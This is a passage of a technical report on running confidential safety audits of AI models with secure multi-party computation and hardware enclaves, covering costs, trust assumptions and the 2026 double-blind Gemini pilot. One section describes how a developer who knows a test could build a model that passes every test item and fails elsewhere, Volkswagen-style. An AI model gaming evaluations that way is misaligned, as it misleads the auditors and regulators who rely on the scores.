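With p = 80, for example, a bank's model that approves 50 percent of men must approve between 40 and 62.5 percent of women. Both sides learn whether the model passed. The protocol also computes a short fingerprint of the model and gives it to the regulator, which can use it later to check a disputed decision. As in the Boston study, the protection holds only if both institutions are semi-honest and don't collude.

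PrivFair went further by hiding all the test data, including the labels. Pentyala and colleagues tested it on a 1.48-million-parameter network that recognises emotions in faces, using 56 images. They compared a setup with two computing parties, where each trusts only itself, to a setup with three, where at most one is dishonest.

| Computing parties | Semi-honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 5,866 seconds | 42,745 seconds |
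| Three | 30 seconds | 199 seconds |

Adding a third party made the audit about 200 times as fast. With protection against malicious behaviour, it took a little over three minutes instead of almost 12 hours. But A and B would have to find a third party that neither controls and that won't collude with either.

In the slowest run, classifying the images took 42,516 seconds and computing the fairness measures took 229. A and B could therefore use more elaborate scoring, such as separate scores for biology and chemistry questions, without making the audit much slower. However, each extra number they report is another possible source of output leakage.

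Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021) ran a larger trial in medicine, described in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*. They tested a 7-million-parameter model for diagnosing chest X-rays, using 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India. The software, CrypTFlow2, turned the model's structure into one program for the model owner and another for the hospital, and the two programs computed each diagnosis together without a third party.

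MPC didn't affect accuracy. With or without it, the model ranked a patient with a given condition above a patient without it 89 percent of the time on average for one set of images and 90 percent for the other. But MPC increased the time per image from 0.3 seconds to 15 minutes and required 60 gigabytes of communication per image, or about 69 terabytes for the whole collection. According to *EzPC*, an account by Microsoft, which developed the software, a run of 500 images took five days and cost less than $100. The run could have finished in 15 minutes with enough machines working in parallel.

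This was a real test of a realistic model, but rivals would need to agree on a function that reveals less. The hospital's side received the model's prediction for every image, not only its overall accuracy. A competitor could use such predictions to train an imitation. Microsoft illustrates the software with the narrower question of whether the model's accuracy exceeds 70 percent. PrivFair's timings suggest that computing such an answer on shares would add little to the running time. The trial's parties also had less to fear from each other than competitors would, since researchers from both sides co-wrote the paper.

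Sometimes the model doesn't have to run on shares. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness-Guided Testing* (Koll, Abbas and Rosulek, 2026) describes a method for companies that design aircraft engines or chips and hire outside testers. The tester keeps its precise rule for correct behaviour secret, but the designer may see the test inputs, so it runs its system normally on its own machine and enters only the output into the protocol. MPC computes how close the system came to breaking the rule and uses this to choose the next test input, which only the designer sees. Neither side learns how close the system came.

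In a trial with a simulated bicycle, choosing the next input took less than 80 milliseconds, not counting preparation the parties can do in advance. That was at most six times as long as without protection. An AI audit could use the same design if B is willing to show A the questions but wants to hide how it grades the answers. The model's weights would stay out of the protocol, which would save most of the computation. But A could rewrite an embarrassing answer before entering it, and the protocol wouldn't detect this because it assumes semi-honest parties.

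### Several models on one test

An institute might want to use the same hidden test on models from five developers. The computing parties can run the single-model protocol for each developer without opening the totals. They can then compare each hidden total with a threshold and open only the pass-or-fail bits, or compare the totals with one another and open only the ranking. In either case, the same computing parties have to hold the shares of all five totals.

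A ranking or a set of pass-or-fail results reveals much less information than the scores do. Five scores between 0 and 500 could convey up to 45 bits, a ranking without ties up to 7 bits, and five pass-or-fail results up to 5 bits. However, a ranking doesn't show whether the models are safe, because one would come first even if all five were dangerous.

*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) explains why the test should stay secret between uses. Its main example is Volkswagen, which designed diesel engines to run cleanly under official emissions test conditions and pollute more on the road. The paper proves that for any finite test of a task with unlimited possible inputs, some model answers every test item correctly and every other input wrongly. A developer who knows the test could in principle build such a model, so a perfect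 score would not show that a model works on other inputs. MPC keeps the developer from seeing the test, so the institute can reuse it.

A developer could still learn about the test questions by submitting many slightly different models and seeing which ones pass. Buchsbaum and colleagues therefore add random noise to each total before comparing it with the pass mark. Their proof uses differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the distribution of a released result. It shows that *n* test items are enough to safely judge a number of models that grows almost as fast as *n*², even if developers adapt each new model to the earlier results. The protocol itself must generate the noise, because a party that knew the noise could subtract it.

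The number of test items the proof requires is enormous. If α is half the margin around the pass mark within which errors are acceptable, the formulas are

ε = α/13, n = (2/ε²) ln(8/δ)

where δ is a tiny number that depends on α and on the acceptable chance of failure. Suppose the institute wants to tell models at least 10 percentage points above the pass mark from those at least 10 points below it, with 90 percent confidence over the whole series. It would need about six million test items. The proof covers the worst case, so a smaller test may hold up well in practice, but an institute with 500 expert-written questions could not rely on this guarantee.

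The experiment in the same paper applied a lender's private model, made of 32 small decision trees, to the private financial data of loan customers. Three servers, one of which could be malicious, took 15.4 seconds and exchanged about 125 megabytes each. Buchsbaum and colleagues left out the noisy pass mark, though they expected it to add little time.

### A regression over several companies' failures

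Companies could also learn from one another's failures without testing any model inside the protocol. In the earlier example, developers do this by pooling their records of attempts to trick their models and applying the regression protocol directly.

The companies may want to reveal only which features predict failure, and not the coefficients. They can do this by testing each coefficient on shares before opening anything. By the usual statistical standard, feature *j* has a clear effect if

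βⱼ² > 3.84 Vⱼⱼ, where V = [ Σ σ(xᵢ·β) (1 − σ(xᵢ·β)) xᵢxᵢᵀ ]⁻¹

Vⱼⱼ measures the uncertainty of the coefficient. The parties can compute it from shares they already hold, but they need one more matrix inversion at the end. They can't reuse the fixed bound from the fitting stage, because that would make the estimates look more certain than they are. The final output for each feature would be "raises", "lowers" or "unclear".

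The model should also include a separate baseline for each company, and the parties should keep those baselines secret. Without separate baselines, if the company with the weakest safeguards happened to record mostly German prompts, German would appear to cause failures. The companies would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a dangerous answer, since MPC can't reconcile two different definitions.

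The closest existing system is for hospitals. A hospital that wants to predict deaths in intensive care can often improve its model with another hospital's records, but a badly matched partner can make the model worse. *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (Fuentes, Xu and Chen, 2025) presents Secure-KL, a method that lets two hospitals find out how well their records match before sharing any. The hospitals fit a logistic regression on secret shares of their records to predict which hospital a record came from. They then reveal only its average score on the first hospital's records. A score of 0.5 or less means that the regression can't tell the two sets apart, so the partner's data are probably useful.

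Fuentes and colleagues tried this on real records from 12 US hospitals. The private scores ranked the potential partners much as ordinary computation did, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 means identical rankings) and a range of 0.69 to 1 across hospitals. Predictions improved for 10 of the 12 hospitals when each added data from its best-ranked partner, and for all 12 when each added data from two or three partners.

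The private method had only a small advantage over sharing a sample of records. With three partners, the median gain on a standard accuracy measure running from 0 to 1 was 0.020 with the private method and 0.0178 when hospitals showed each other 300 of their 3,000 records. The private method's main benefit is that hospitals share no records. Fuentes and colleagues also found development awkward because MPC hides the error curves that engineers normally use to adjust the fitting. They assume semi-honest hospitals and warn that this assumption is harder to justify in more competitive industries, which would include frontier AI.

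Companies may also want to know whether a rival's records would improve one particular model. Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun (2022), in *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing*, estimate this without retraining the model. The predicted change in the model's error is

change ≈ −gᵀH⁻¹d

where *g* is the gradient of the error on the model owner's test data, *d* is the gradient on the new data, and H is the Hessian on the original training data. The model owner can compute gᵀH⁻¹ alone, without MPC. Only *d* and the final multiplication require work on shares. Both sides learn the estimated value, or just one bit that says whether it passes a threshold.

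The method ranked datasets with different amounts of mislabelled data almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Further training on shares could do as well or slightly better, but with the wrong settings the correlation fell as low as 0.58. *Better Incentives* (Xu, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 for 100 datasets in which some classes were rare. These experiments used logistic models and semi-honest parties, so they are weak evidence of how the method would work with large language models or with companies that cheat.

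More recent systems deal with cheating. PrivaDE (2025) scores a dataset against a private model and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the model ran correctly, without revealing anything else about the hidden data. SecDVA also protects against malicious participants, using a trusted dealer, and it ties the seller to one dataset so that the seller can't swap in another later.

Wang and colleagues tried SecDVA on ViT-Tiny, a small image model with the same basic architecture as language models. To save time, they used only its last attention layer. Estimating how new data would change the model still took 8,572 seconds (nearly two and a half hours) and 6,674 gigabytes of communication. The test ran in a single thread over a simulated fast local network. More processors could shorten it, but communication between two companies in different cities would be much slower.

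### No rival frontier developers have done this yet

No two rival frontier developers have publicly reported using MPC to test each other's models. Beers and Toner describe a trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, but it used an enclave rather than MPC.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) also used an enclave. They ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and on a private set from Singapore's AI safety institute. They believe it was the first time this technology had protected one organisation's frontier-class weights and another's closed benchmark at once. They describe an enclave as a way to achieve secure multi-party computation, but its privacy comes from the hardware and not from secret shares. Neither MLCommons nor the institute sells a competing model.

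No one has yet shown that MPC is practical for a frontier model. The X-ray model, the largest in the MPC trials above, had 7 million parameters, while even small modern language models often have several billion.

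## How large a model can be tested this way, and at what cost?

Researchers have run much larger models than the X-ray classifier on secret data, though not in audits between rivals. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, found that the largest of these models had 13 billion parameters, a record that has stood since 2024. Public models have meanwhile passed a trillion parameters. Part of the difficulty is that cryptography makes some of the fastest steps in a language model the slowest.

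### Why the small steps become expensive

Almost all language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of similar layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by large tables of weights. Between these matrix products it applies three kinds of curved function:

- **Softmax** turns a row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The model uses them to decide how much attention each token pays to the others.
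- **GELU**, or a similar curve, bends each number separately.
- **Layer normalisation** rescales each token's numbers, which involves dividing by a square root.

On an ordinary chip, the matrix products take most of the time. For example, when a layer turns 4,096 numbers per token into 16,384 for a 128-token question, the matrix product needs 8.6 billion multiplications, while the GELU step after it processes only 2.1 million numbers.

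But none of the 8.6 billion multiplications depends on the result of another. The parties can mask whole matrices with a matrix version of the random triples described earlier, exchange the masked matrices once and do the rest on their own machines. They can reuse the masked weights, so for each new question a party sends only about half a million masked inputs for this product.

A softmax has to happen in order. For a row of 128 scores, the parties

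1. find the highest score in a knockout with seven levels of comparisons, and subtract it from every score to keep the numbers small;
2. compute the exponentials, for example with the approximation eˣ ≈ (1 + x/256)²⁵⁶, which takes eight squarings in a row;
3. add up the exponentials, compute one divided by the sum through repeated multiplication, and multiply each exponential by the result.

If each comparison takes eight rounds of messages and the division takes ten, one softmax needs 7×8 + 8 + 10 + 1 = 75 rounds, while a matrix product needs one. In a model with 32 layers, the softmaxes alone would need 2,400 rounds. The parties would spend 96 seconds waiting for messages if each round took 40 milliseconds, as on a long-distance connection, or about a quarter of a second if each took 0.1 milliseconds, as in a single building.

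*SecONNds* (2025) reports that secure comparisons took 61 to 76 percent of the running time for image-recognition networks. Transformer systems rely on the same comparisons.

Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the messages, because A can run the whole model on B's encrypted questions. However, an encrypted number can be multiplied only a limited number of times in a row before A has to refresh it, which is slow. Long chains of dependent steps are therefore slow here too. Das and colleagues note that GELU adds the most overhead in MPC because of the data the parties must send to compute it, while under homomorphic encryption the square root in layer normalisation adds the most.

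### Preparation, helpers and distance

The parties can prepare the random numbers before they know the questions, and many papers leave this preparation out of their timings. SIGMA, the system that holds the 13-billion-parameter record, is an example. A dealer gives the two parties special keys for comparing hidden numbers, which makes the online part, run once the questions are known, fast. But Das and colleagues report that one pass through a model of 7 to 13 billion parameters uses 255 to 419 gigabytes of keys. For a 70-billion-parameter model they project 1.4 terabytes, which would take about 20 minutes to deliver over a fast local network, compared with less than two minutes for the online part.

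A helper can also speed up the calculation itself. In a three-party system called PUMA, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 164 seconds to generate one token. BumbleBee, which has two parties and no helper, takes 832 seconds for a model of similar size. The hardware and networks differed, so the helper doesn't explain the whole gap. *SecMoE* (2026) describes another case, SHAFT, which uses a trusted dealer to compute softmax in a fixed number of rounds, however long the row is.

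Moving the machines closer together reduces delay, but the parties still have to send the data. At 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project 18 to 58 gigabytes per token for the interactive systems. Over an ordinary 100-megabit connection, sending the data for each token would alone take 24 to 77 minutes.

### What 62 systems have shown

Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems published between 2022 and July 2026. The largest model protected by conventional cryptography grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, then stopped growing. They count two larger models separately. One has 16.4 billion parameters but uses only about 2.8 billion for each token, and the other has 70 billion but is only partly encrypted.

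Rivals could use only some of these systems. Forty-nine protect both the model and the input. Fifty-five are secure only against semi-honest parties, four are secure against malicious ones, and three are unclear. A company that expects its competitor to cheat would therefore have few options, and protection against cheating takes more resources, as it did in the PrivFair audit.

A and B also can't determine from the published timings which system is fastest. Of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems, only one was directly comparable. In 1,422 pairs the systems relied on different assumptions about who takes part and how they might cheat, and in 999 they changed the model to different degrees. The one pair was comparable because one team rebuilt the other's system, and even those two papers differ on which preparation to count. Das and colleagues assigned the labels behind these counts by hand,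 but even if every missing detail counted as a match, only 93 pairs, under 5 percent, would be comparable. A and B would have to time the candidates themselves, on their own machines and with the same security assumptions.

Several systems have appeared since the review's cutoff. One of these, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ran Llama-3-8B (8 billion parameters) on 128 encrypted tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100 graphics processor and 25.3 seconds on eight. This is much faster than most earlier systems, but the model is no larger.

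*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) hid the user's input to a 72-billion-parameter model. The user masks each input, a server multiplies it by the weights, and the user subtracts the effect of the mask. To reduce the computation needed for this subtraction, the system publishes the product of the weights and a known table, so the weights have to be public. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) also uses public weights. B wouldn't need either system to hide its test from A, because it could download an open model and run it alone. Merbaum and colleagues describe a third system, MOSAIC, that also hides a 72-billion-parameter model from the servers doing most of the computation. But it relies on a trusted processor, adds noise to the outputs and doesn't check the servers' results.

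### What a frontier-sized model might cost

No one has measured conventional protection at 70 or 405 billion parameters, so Das and colleagues projected the cost from smaller models. Where a paper reported several sizes, they fitted

cost ∝ Pᵝ

where P is the number of parameters. For SIGMA's keys, β is 0.72. A 70-billion-parameter model is 5.4 times as large as one with 13 billion, so it needs 5.4^0.72 ≈ 3.4 times as much key material, which turns 419 gigabytes into 1.4 terabytes. Where a paper reported only one size, they assumed a rate of growth.

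| System and setup | 7–13 billion, published | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties and a dealer, online part only | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| PUMA: three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee: two parties | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption, 32 inputs at once | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |
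| NEXUS: one input at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

The times are for a single token. Without cryptographic protection, a 70-billion-parameter model needs tens of milliseconds per token. The formula for SIGMA, fitted to smaller models, predicted the time for 13 billion parameters with an error below 8 percent, but 405 billion is 31 times the size of the largest model in the data. The projections are therefore good enough to judge whether an audit would take days or decades, but not to plan a schedule.

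### An audit of 1,000 questions

Suppose B wants A's model to write 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each, or 300,000 tokens in total. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about five minutes per token for PUMA with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, producing the tokens one after another would take 1.5 million minutes, or about 2.9 years. At the projected 27 minutes per token for a 70-billion-parameter model, it would take more than 15 years.

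The answers don't depend on one another, so the parties could divide them among 100 sets of machines and finish in about ten days, though they would pay for the same amount of computing. However many machines they used, they would need at least 25 hours, because the 300 tokens within an answer have to be generated one after another.

Batching does reduce the amount of computing. One encrypted message can hold thousands of numbers, so a system can process many questions with nearly the same operations as one. In NEXUS, handling 32 inputs together cuts the time per token from 28 minutes to 52 seconds, so 300,000 tokens would take six months instead of 16 years. However, the first result takes longer to arrive. *MOAI* (2026) reports 2.36 minutes per input for BERT, a small transformer, but this is an average over a batch of 256 inputs. The whole batch takes about ten hours, which is usually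 acceptable for an audit.

Multiple-choice questions save much more, because the parties need only one pass through the model per question. The table still uses five minutes per pass, although a long question would take longer.

| Test | Passes through the model | Time in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers of 300 tokens | 300,000 | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 multiple-choice questions | 1,000 | 3.5 days |
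| 250 multiple-choice questions | 250 | 21 hours |

The smaller sample gives a less precise score. If the model gets about half the questions right, the margin of error is 3 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 6 with 250. A sample of 250 may be enough to tell whether a model is above or below a danger threshold if its score is far from the threshold, but not if it is close.

At the speeds reported by You and colleagues, 1,000 questions of 128 tokens would take about 26 hours on one H100. Eight H100s would take seven hours if they all worked on each question together, or just over three if the questions were divided among them. These times cover computing the model's last internal values, but not scoring. A and B would need a further protocol to turn those values into a hidden count. Without it, B, who normally holds the decryption key, would see far more than the score.

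An earlier test came close to this kind of audit. Microsoft researchers built a platform that let model owners and test owners choose how to run a private test. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compared three of the options: a trusted third party that sees everything, an enclave, and Microsoft's EzPC software, which uses MPC. The comparison used public models and datasets and estimated the time per item from ten samples.

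| Model and test | Third party (seconds per item) | Enclave (seconds per item) | EzPC (seconds per item) | Data sent by EzPC for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, 1,821 film-review sentences | 0.0014 | 0.0016 | 1.32 | 1.4 terabytes |
| Airavata, 5,010 Hindi language items | 0.0083 | 0.0085 | 12.16 | 76 terabytes |
| Llama2-7B, 5,153 missing-word passages | 0.0530 | 0.0535 | 12.27 | 199 terabytes |

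At that speed, EzPC would finish all 5,153 passages in under 18 hours. Rajore and colleagues call this "tractable", and for a one-off audit it is. But their two machines shared a 24-gigabit connection, and over a 1-gigabit line, sending the data for the Llama test would take more than 18 days. EzPC ran SIGMA, whose published times cover only the online phase, so preparing and delivering the keys would probably add to the total. The enclave added almost no time.

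The shortcuts work less well for current models, which often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A test that requires an immediate answer letter could underestimate what such a model can do. But generating 5,000 tokens of reasoning at five minutes per token would take about 17 days for a single question.

Long questions also increase the workload, because attention compares every token with every other. A question of 2,048 tokens has 256 times as many pairs as one of 128. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a different kind of model, whose workload grows in proportion to length. Even so, a small 12-layer model took 77 minutes to process 2,048 tokens on one processor.

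### The design stays visible

Like the smaller systems described earlier, most transformer systems hide a model's weights but not its design. Das and colleagues found that the input length is usually visible too.

The design could be valuable to a rival. A standard transformer with L layers and *d* numbers per token has roughly 12Ld² parameters. If B learns that A's model has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers per token, it can work out that the model has about 64 billion parameters and use that figure to estimate what A pays to run it. If the design includes an unusual layer, B could also learn an idea that took A years to develop.

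A could hide the model's size by adding layers whose weights are all zero. In most transformers, each layer adds its result to its input, so these extra layers wouldn't change the output. A and B could agree on a maximum size, and A could pad the model to that size with hidden zeros. But each test would then take as long as it would for a model of the maximum size. In PUMA's projected times, padding a 70-billion-parameter model to 405 billion increases the time per token almost sixfold, from 27 minutes to 2.6 hours.

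Padding doesn't hide which functions the model uses. To hide them, the parties could compute every function on an agreed list and use hidden bits to keep the right results, but the amount of computation would grow with the list. This wouldn't work for a layer whose design A doesn't want to put on the list.

Mixture-of-experts models have a similar problem. They save work by sending each token through only a few of their experts, but the choice of experts depends on B's secret question. The parties must therefore either make that choice using secret shares or run every expert. In the 16.4-billion-parameter model that Das and colleagues list, running every expert would use about six times as many parameters per token.

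Rajore and colleagues point out that an enclave can hide the design along with the weights.

### The tested model is not quite the real one

Approximating the curved functions changes the model under test, and most systems do it. Das and colleagues classed 40 of the 62 systems as approximate, 14 as changing the model's structure, and only seven as running the model exactly.

The approximation of eˣ used in the softmax example shows how the error arises. At x = −1 it gives 0.3672 instead of 0.3679. At x = −4 the result is 3 percent too low, and at x = −600 it is a huge positive number instead of nearly zero. Protocols avoid such failures by treating very negative inputs as zero, but each shortcut works only within the range its designers expected. An unusual question, such as one meant to trick the model, is more likely to produce values outside that range.

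Good systems keep the error small on ordinary inputs. The relative error in the last internal values of Llama-3-8B was 0.035 percent in one measurement (You and colleagues). *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly unchanged accuracy for BERT on selected language tasks. Neither result shows how a model behaves on questions about biological weapons. Small errors can also grow when a model writes free text, because one different token can change all the text that follows.

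Some methods, such as FESC, also involve retraining the model to work better with the approximations. The tested weights then differ from those in the product. In an audit, retraining would also give A a chance to make the model look safer.

A protocol could keep all private data secret and still produce a misleading score, because the security proof doesn't cover numerical error. FESC, for example, proves security for the approximated model and treats numerical error separately.

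When A and B compare the ordinary and the protected version on public questions, they should count how many individual answers change, because two versions can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes. If none of 300 randomly chosen answers changes, they can be 95 percent confident that the approximation changes fewer than about 1 percent of answers to questions of that kind. On a test of 500 similar questions, they would then expect it to change the number of correct answers by at most about five. B would have to believe that A used its real model for the comparison and that the public questions resemble the secret ones.

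## What do secure hardware enclaves offer instead?

An enclave uses a computer as the trusted referee, which MPC replaces with an exchange of messages. A's weights and B's questions enter the same machine in encrypted form. The processor decrypts them in an area that the machine's operator cannot read, and the ordinary model answers the questions there. This requires no secret shares or approximations of softmax, so the test takes hardly longer than usual. But the parties have to trust the hardware and the companies that make and run it.

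### How a computer can do the referee's job

Chip makers such as Intel and AMD burn secret numbers into each processor that supports enclaves. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues explain that the rest of the scheme depends on these numbers staying secret.

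The chip creates a key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. The operator, usually a cloud company, can copy the memory or the disk but should get only encrypted data.

A and B also need to know what software the machine is running. As the machine loads each layer, from the firmware up to the audit program, it computes a hash of that layer, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip then signs a report containing these hashes, called an attestation. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, this lets users get their information from the chip itself instead of relying on the operator's word.

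Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that an audit between A and B could follow:

1. A or B rents a machine and starts the enclave with software that both have agreed on. Whoever does this can switch the enclave off but gains no other privilege.
2. B sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave returns a signed report with that number, the fingerprints of its software and a new public key that it has just created.
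3. B checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. A does the same separately.
4. Each party encrypts its secrets and its code so that only this enclave can read them, and uploads them.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it.
6. The enclave sends the result to one party or both, as they agreed beforehand, and shuts down.

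Each item in the report prevents a specific attack. Without the random number, the operator could show B an old report from a machine that has since changed. Without the new public key, the operator could forward a genuine report from one machine and collect B's questions on another. The fingerprints help only if B knows which software they belong to, so the software should have a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file and fingerprint. B can compile it itself or rely on anyone it trusts to do so.

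Software with a correct fingerprint can still be unsafe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, so an administrator could change the code after the chip had signed the report. The operating system therefore has to come without remote login, keyboard or screen, and the programs must be able to send data out only through the agreed channel.

### Whom the parties have to trust

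An enclave can be defeated if its operator and the chip maker work together. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the guarantee is strong only if the parties think such collusion unlikely. If the maker lost control of its certification keys, someone could also pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. The lowest layers of software, such as the processor's built-in microcode, are closed-source, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. However, every customer gets the same microcode, which makes it hard to aim a hidden flaw at a particular audit.

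The software above that layer, including the operating system, drivers and audit program, also has to be sound, because a flaw in any part of it could expose both secrets. In two-party MPC, A has to trust only the cryptography and its own machines, and its weights never leave those machines in readable form. An enclave holds both the weights and the questions in readable form, and only the chip's protection keeps the operator from reading them.

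### Approving code that neither side may read

Both parties are supposed to read all the code before they approve it. This is easy for a program that compares two millionaires' bank balances, but in an audit, B's scoring method and A's inference code may each be secret.

Trask and colleagues' solution is to let each party black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions on an agreed allow-list. Even a secret model design is a long sequence of basic operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, which A can take from public libraries like PyTorch. None of these operations can send data anywhere. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code calls nothing outside the list, and the other party receives an attestation of the check along with the redacted code. A's code would fail the check if it contained a hidden instruction to send B's questions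 over the network.

The allow-list restricts which functions the code can use but not what it calculates with them. B's scoring code could use only permitted arithmetic and still produce a "score" whose digits encode some of A's weights. Trask and colleagues want B's list to contain only functions that don't leak A's property, but whether a multiplication leaks anything depends on what the program does with the product. So A still needs a limit on what the program may release, such as a single whole number from 0 to 500.

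### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

The 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute tested this procedure on a small scale, using GPT-2 and five rows of the public biology dataset. The software worked across two organisations, and the trial produced a list of missing security features.

The pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put real secrets at risk. Google announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, ran the AILuminate test with prompts from the benchmark's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. These prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute designed its prompts to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

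The AILuminate test ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor, which used Intel's TDX enclave technology, and one Nvidia H100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into the enclave and ran the model with its own serving software. Trask and colleagues don't give the model's size, but if all the weights were in the H100's memory, the model had at most about 40 billion parameters at the usual two bytes each, or 80 billion at one byte each. Even 40 billion is about three times the 13-billion-parameter record for MPC.

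OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI and the Singapore institute did not see the weights, and that Google DeepMind did not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI, however, decrypted the responses and its staff graded them by hand. The pilot therefore released far more than the general design, which sends the evaluator only aggregate figures. Human graders may need full transcripts, but if B were a competitor, it would then have a collection of A's answers on the most sensitive subjects.

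Neither the technical paper nor the accounts by Google and OpenMined give the model's scores or the number of prompts. They show that a developer and two test owners were willing to trust an enclave with real assets, but not how safe the model is. Staff from all the participating organisations wrote the technical paper, so it is not an outside check of the security.

### What AVERI had to accept

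Trask and colleagues are open about three gaps in the pilot.

- **Some code stayed closed.** Google's model relied on proprietary functions, and the team decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. AVERI could therefore not inspect all the code or check all of it against an allow-list. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it.
- **Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system.** Google publishes its source code and the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce the exact file.
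- **Google was part of the attestation.** The pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report.

Each gap might be tolerable alone, but Google also owned the model and operated the cloud, so much of AVERI's protection against Google depended on Google's own code, services and data centre. The closed code is the most serious gap because it ran in the same enclave as the prompts. Limits on the enclave's outgoing connections would still have made it hard for that code to send data out, but AVERI had to trust that software it could not rebuild would enforce those limits.

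Google's weights were much better protected, since they never left its own infrastructure. Two rivals would want more equal terms, so they might rent from a cloud that neither of them owns. Their choice would be limited, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run large clouds and also build AI models or invest in companies that do.

Trask and colleagues found that the legal agreements and the code review took the most effort. Hardware speed wasn't the main obstacle. Rivals using MPC would also need legal agreements and code review.

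### A prototype with a public record

After the pilot, an outsider must rely on the participants' account of what happened. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol in which the enclave produces evidence that anyone can check.

The developer and the auditor each upload their encrypted files to a fresh enclave. The enclave computes a hash of the model and a hash of the test with its scoring code. It then runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps malicious code in the model or the test from tampering with the measurements. At the end it signs a statement of the form

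(hash of model, hash of test) → result

and publishes it in a public log. The hashes reveal neither the weights nor the questions, but they act as commitments. If A later claims that the score belongs to a different model, or B that it used a different test, the hashes won't match.

The protocol also lets a customer use the model after the audit in another enclave, which checks the log and stops if the loaded model's hash differs from the audited model's. Each answer comes with a signed record linking the prompt, the response and the audit result, which the customer can show to a regulator if the model misbehaves.

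Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. These enclaves had no graphics processor and little memory, so the team compressed each weight to four bits. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks to compare the compressed model in the enclave with the same compressed model on an ordinary processor and the uncompressed model on a graphics processor.

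| | Enclave | Same processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Almost all of the hundredfold slowdown came from running without a graphics processor. The enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10 percent. The cost more than doubled, mainly because the team had to rent a larger machine to leave enough cores for the enclave.

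The lower accuracy seems to come from the compression and a shorter limit on the text the model could process, since the compressed model did about as badly outside the enclave. But a score 7.5 percentage points too low could make a dangerous model look safer than it is, so compression can distort an audit's results just as a poor approximation in MPC can. The protocol lets a developer compress the model inside an enclave, which then certifies that the compressed version came from the original. This prevents the developer from substituting a different model, but it doesn't show that the compressed version behaves like the original.

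### Speed and size on newer hardware

Even the slow prototype would be much faster than MPC for the audit of 1,000 answers described earlier. At 1.84 tokens per second, its 300,000 tokens would take about 45 hours and cost about $17. With PUMA and a model of similar size, the same audit would take 2.9 years on one set of machines.

Enclaves that include a graphics processor, such as the one in the pilot, should be faster still. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5 percent, but the figure comes from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which sells the hardware, and they report no measurement from the pilot. The comparison by Rajore and colleagues offers some independent support, since their enclave slowed Llama2-7B by about 1 percent. Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished version of their own system to have about a fivefold overhead. At the speed of their graphics processor, the 300,000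 tokens would take 26 minutes with 5 percent overhead and about two hours with fivefold overhead, both of which are fast enough for an audit.

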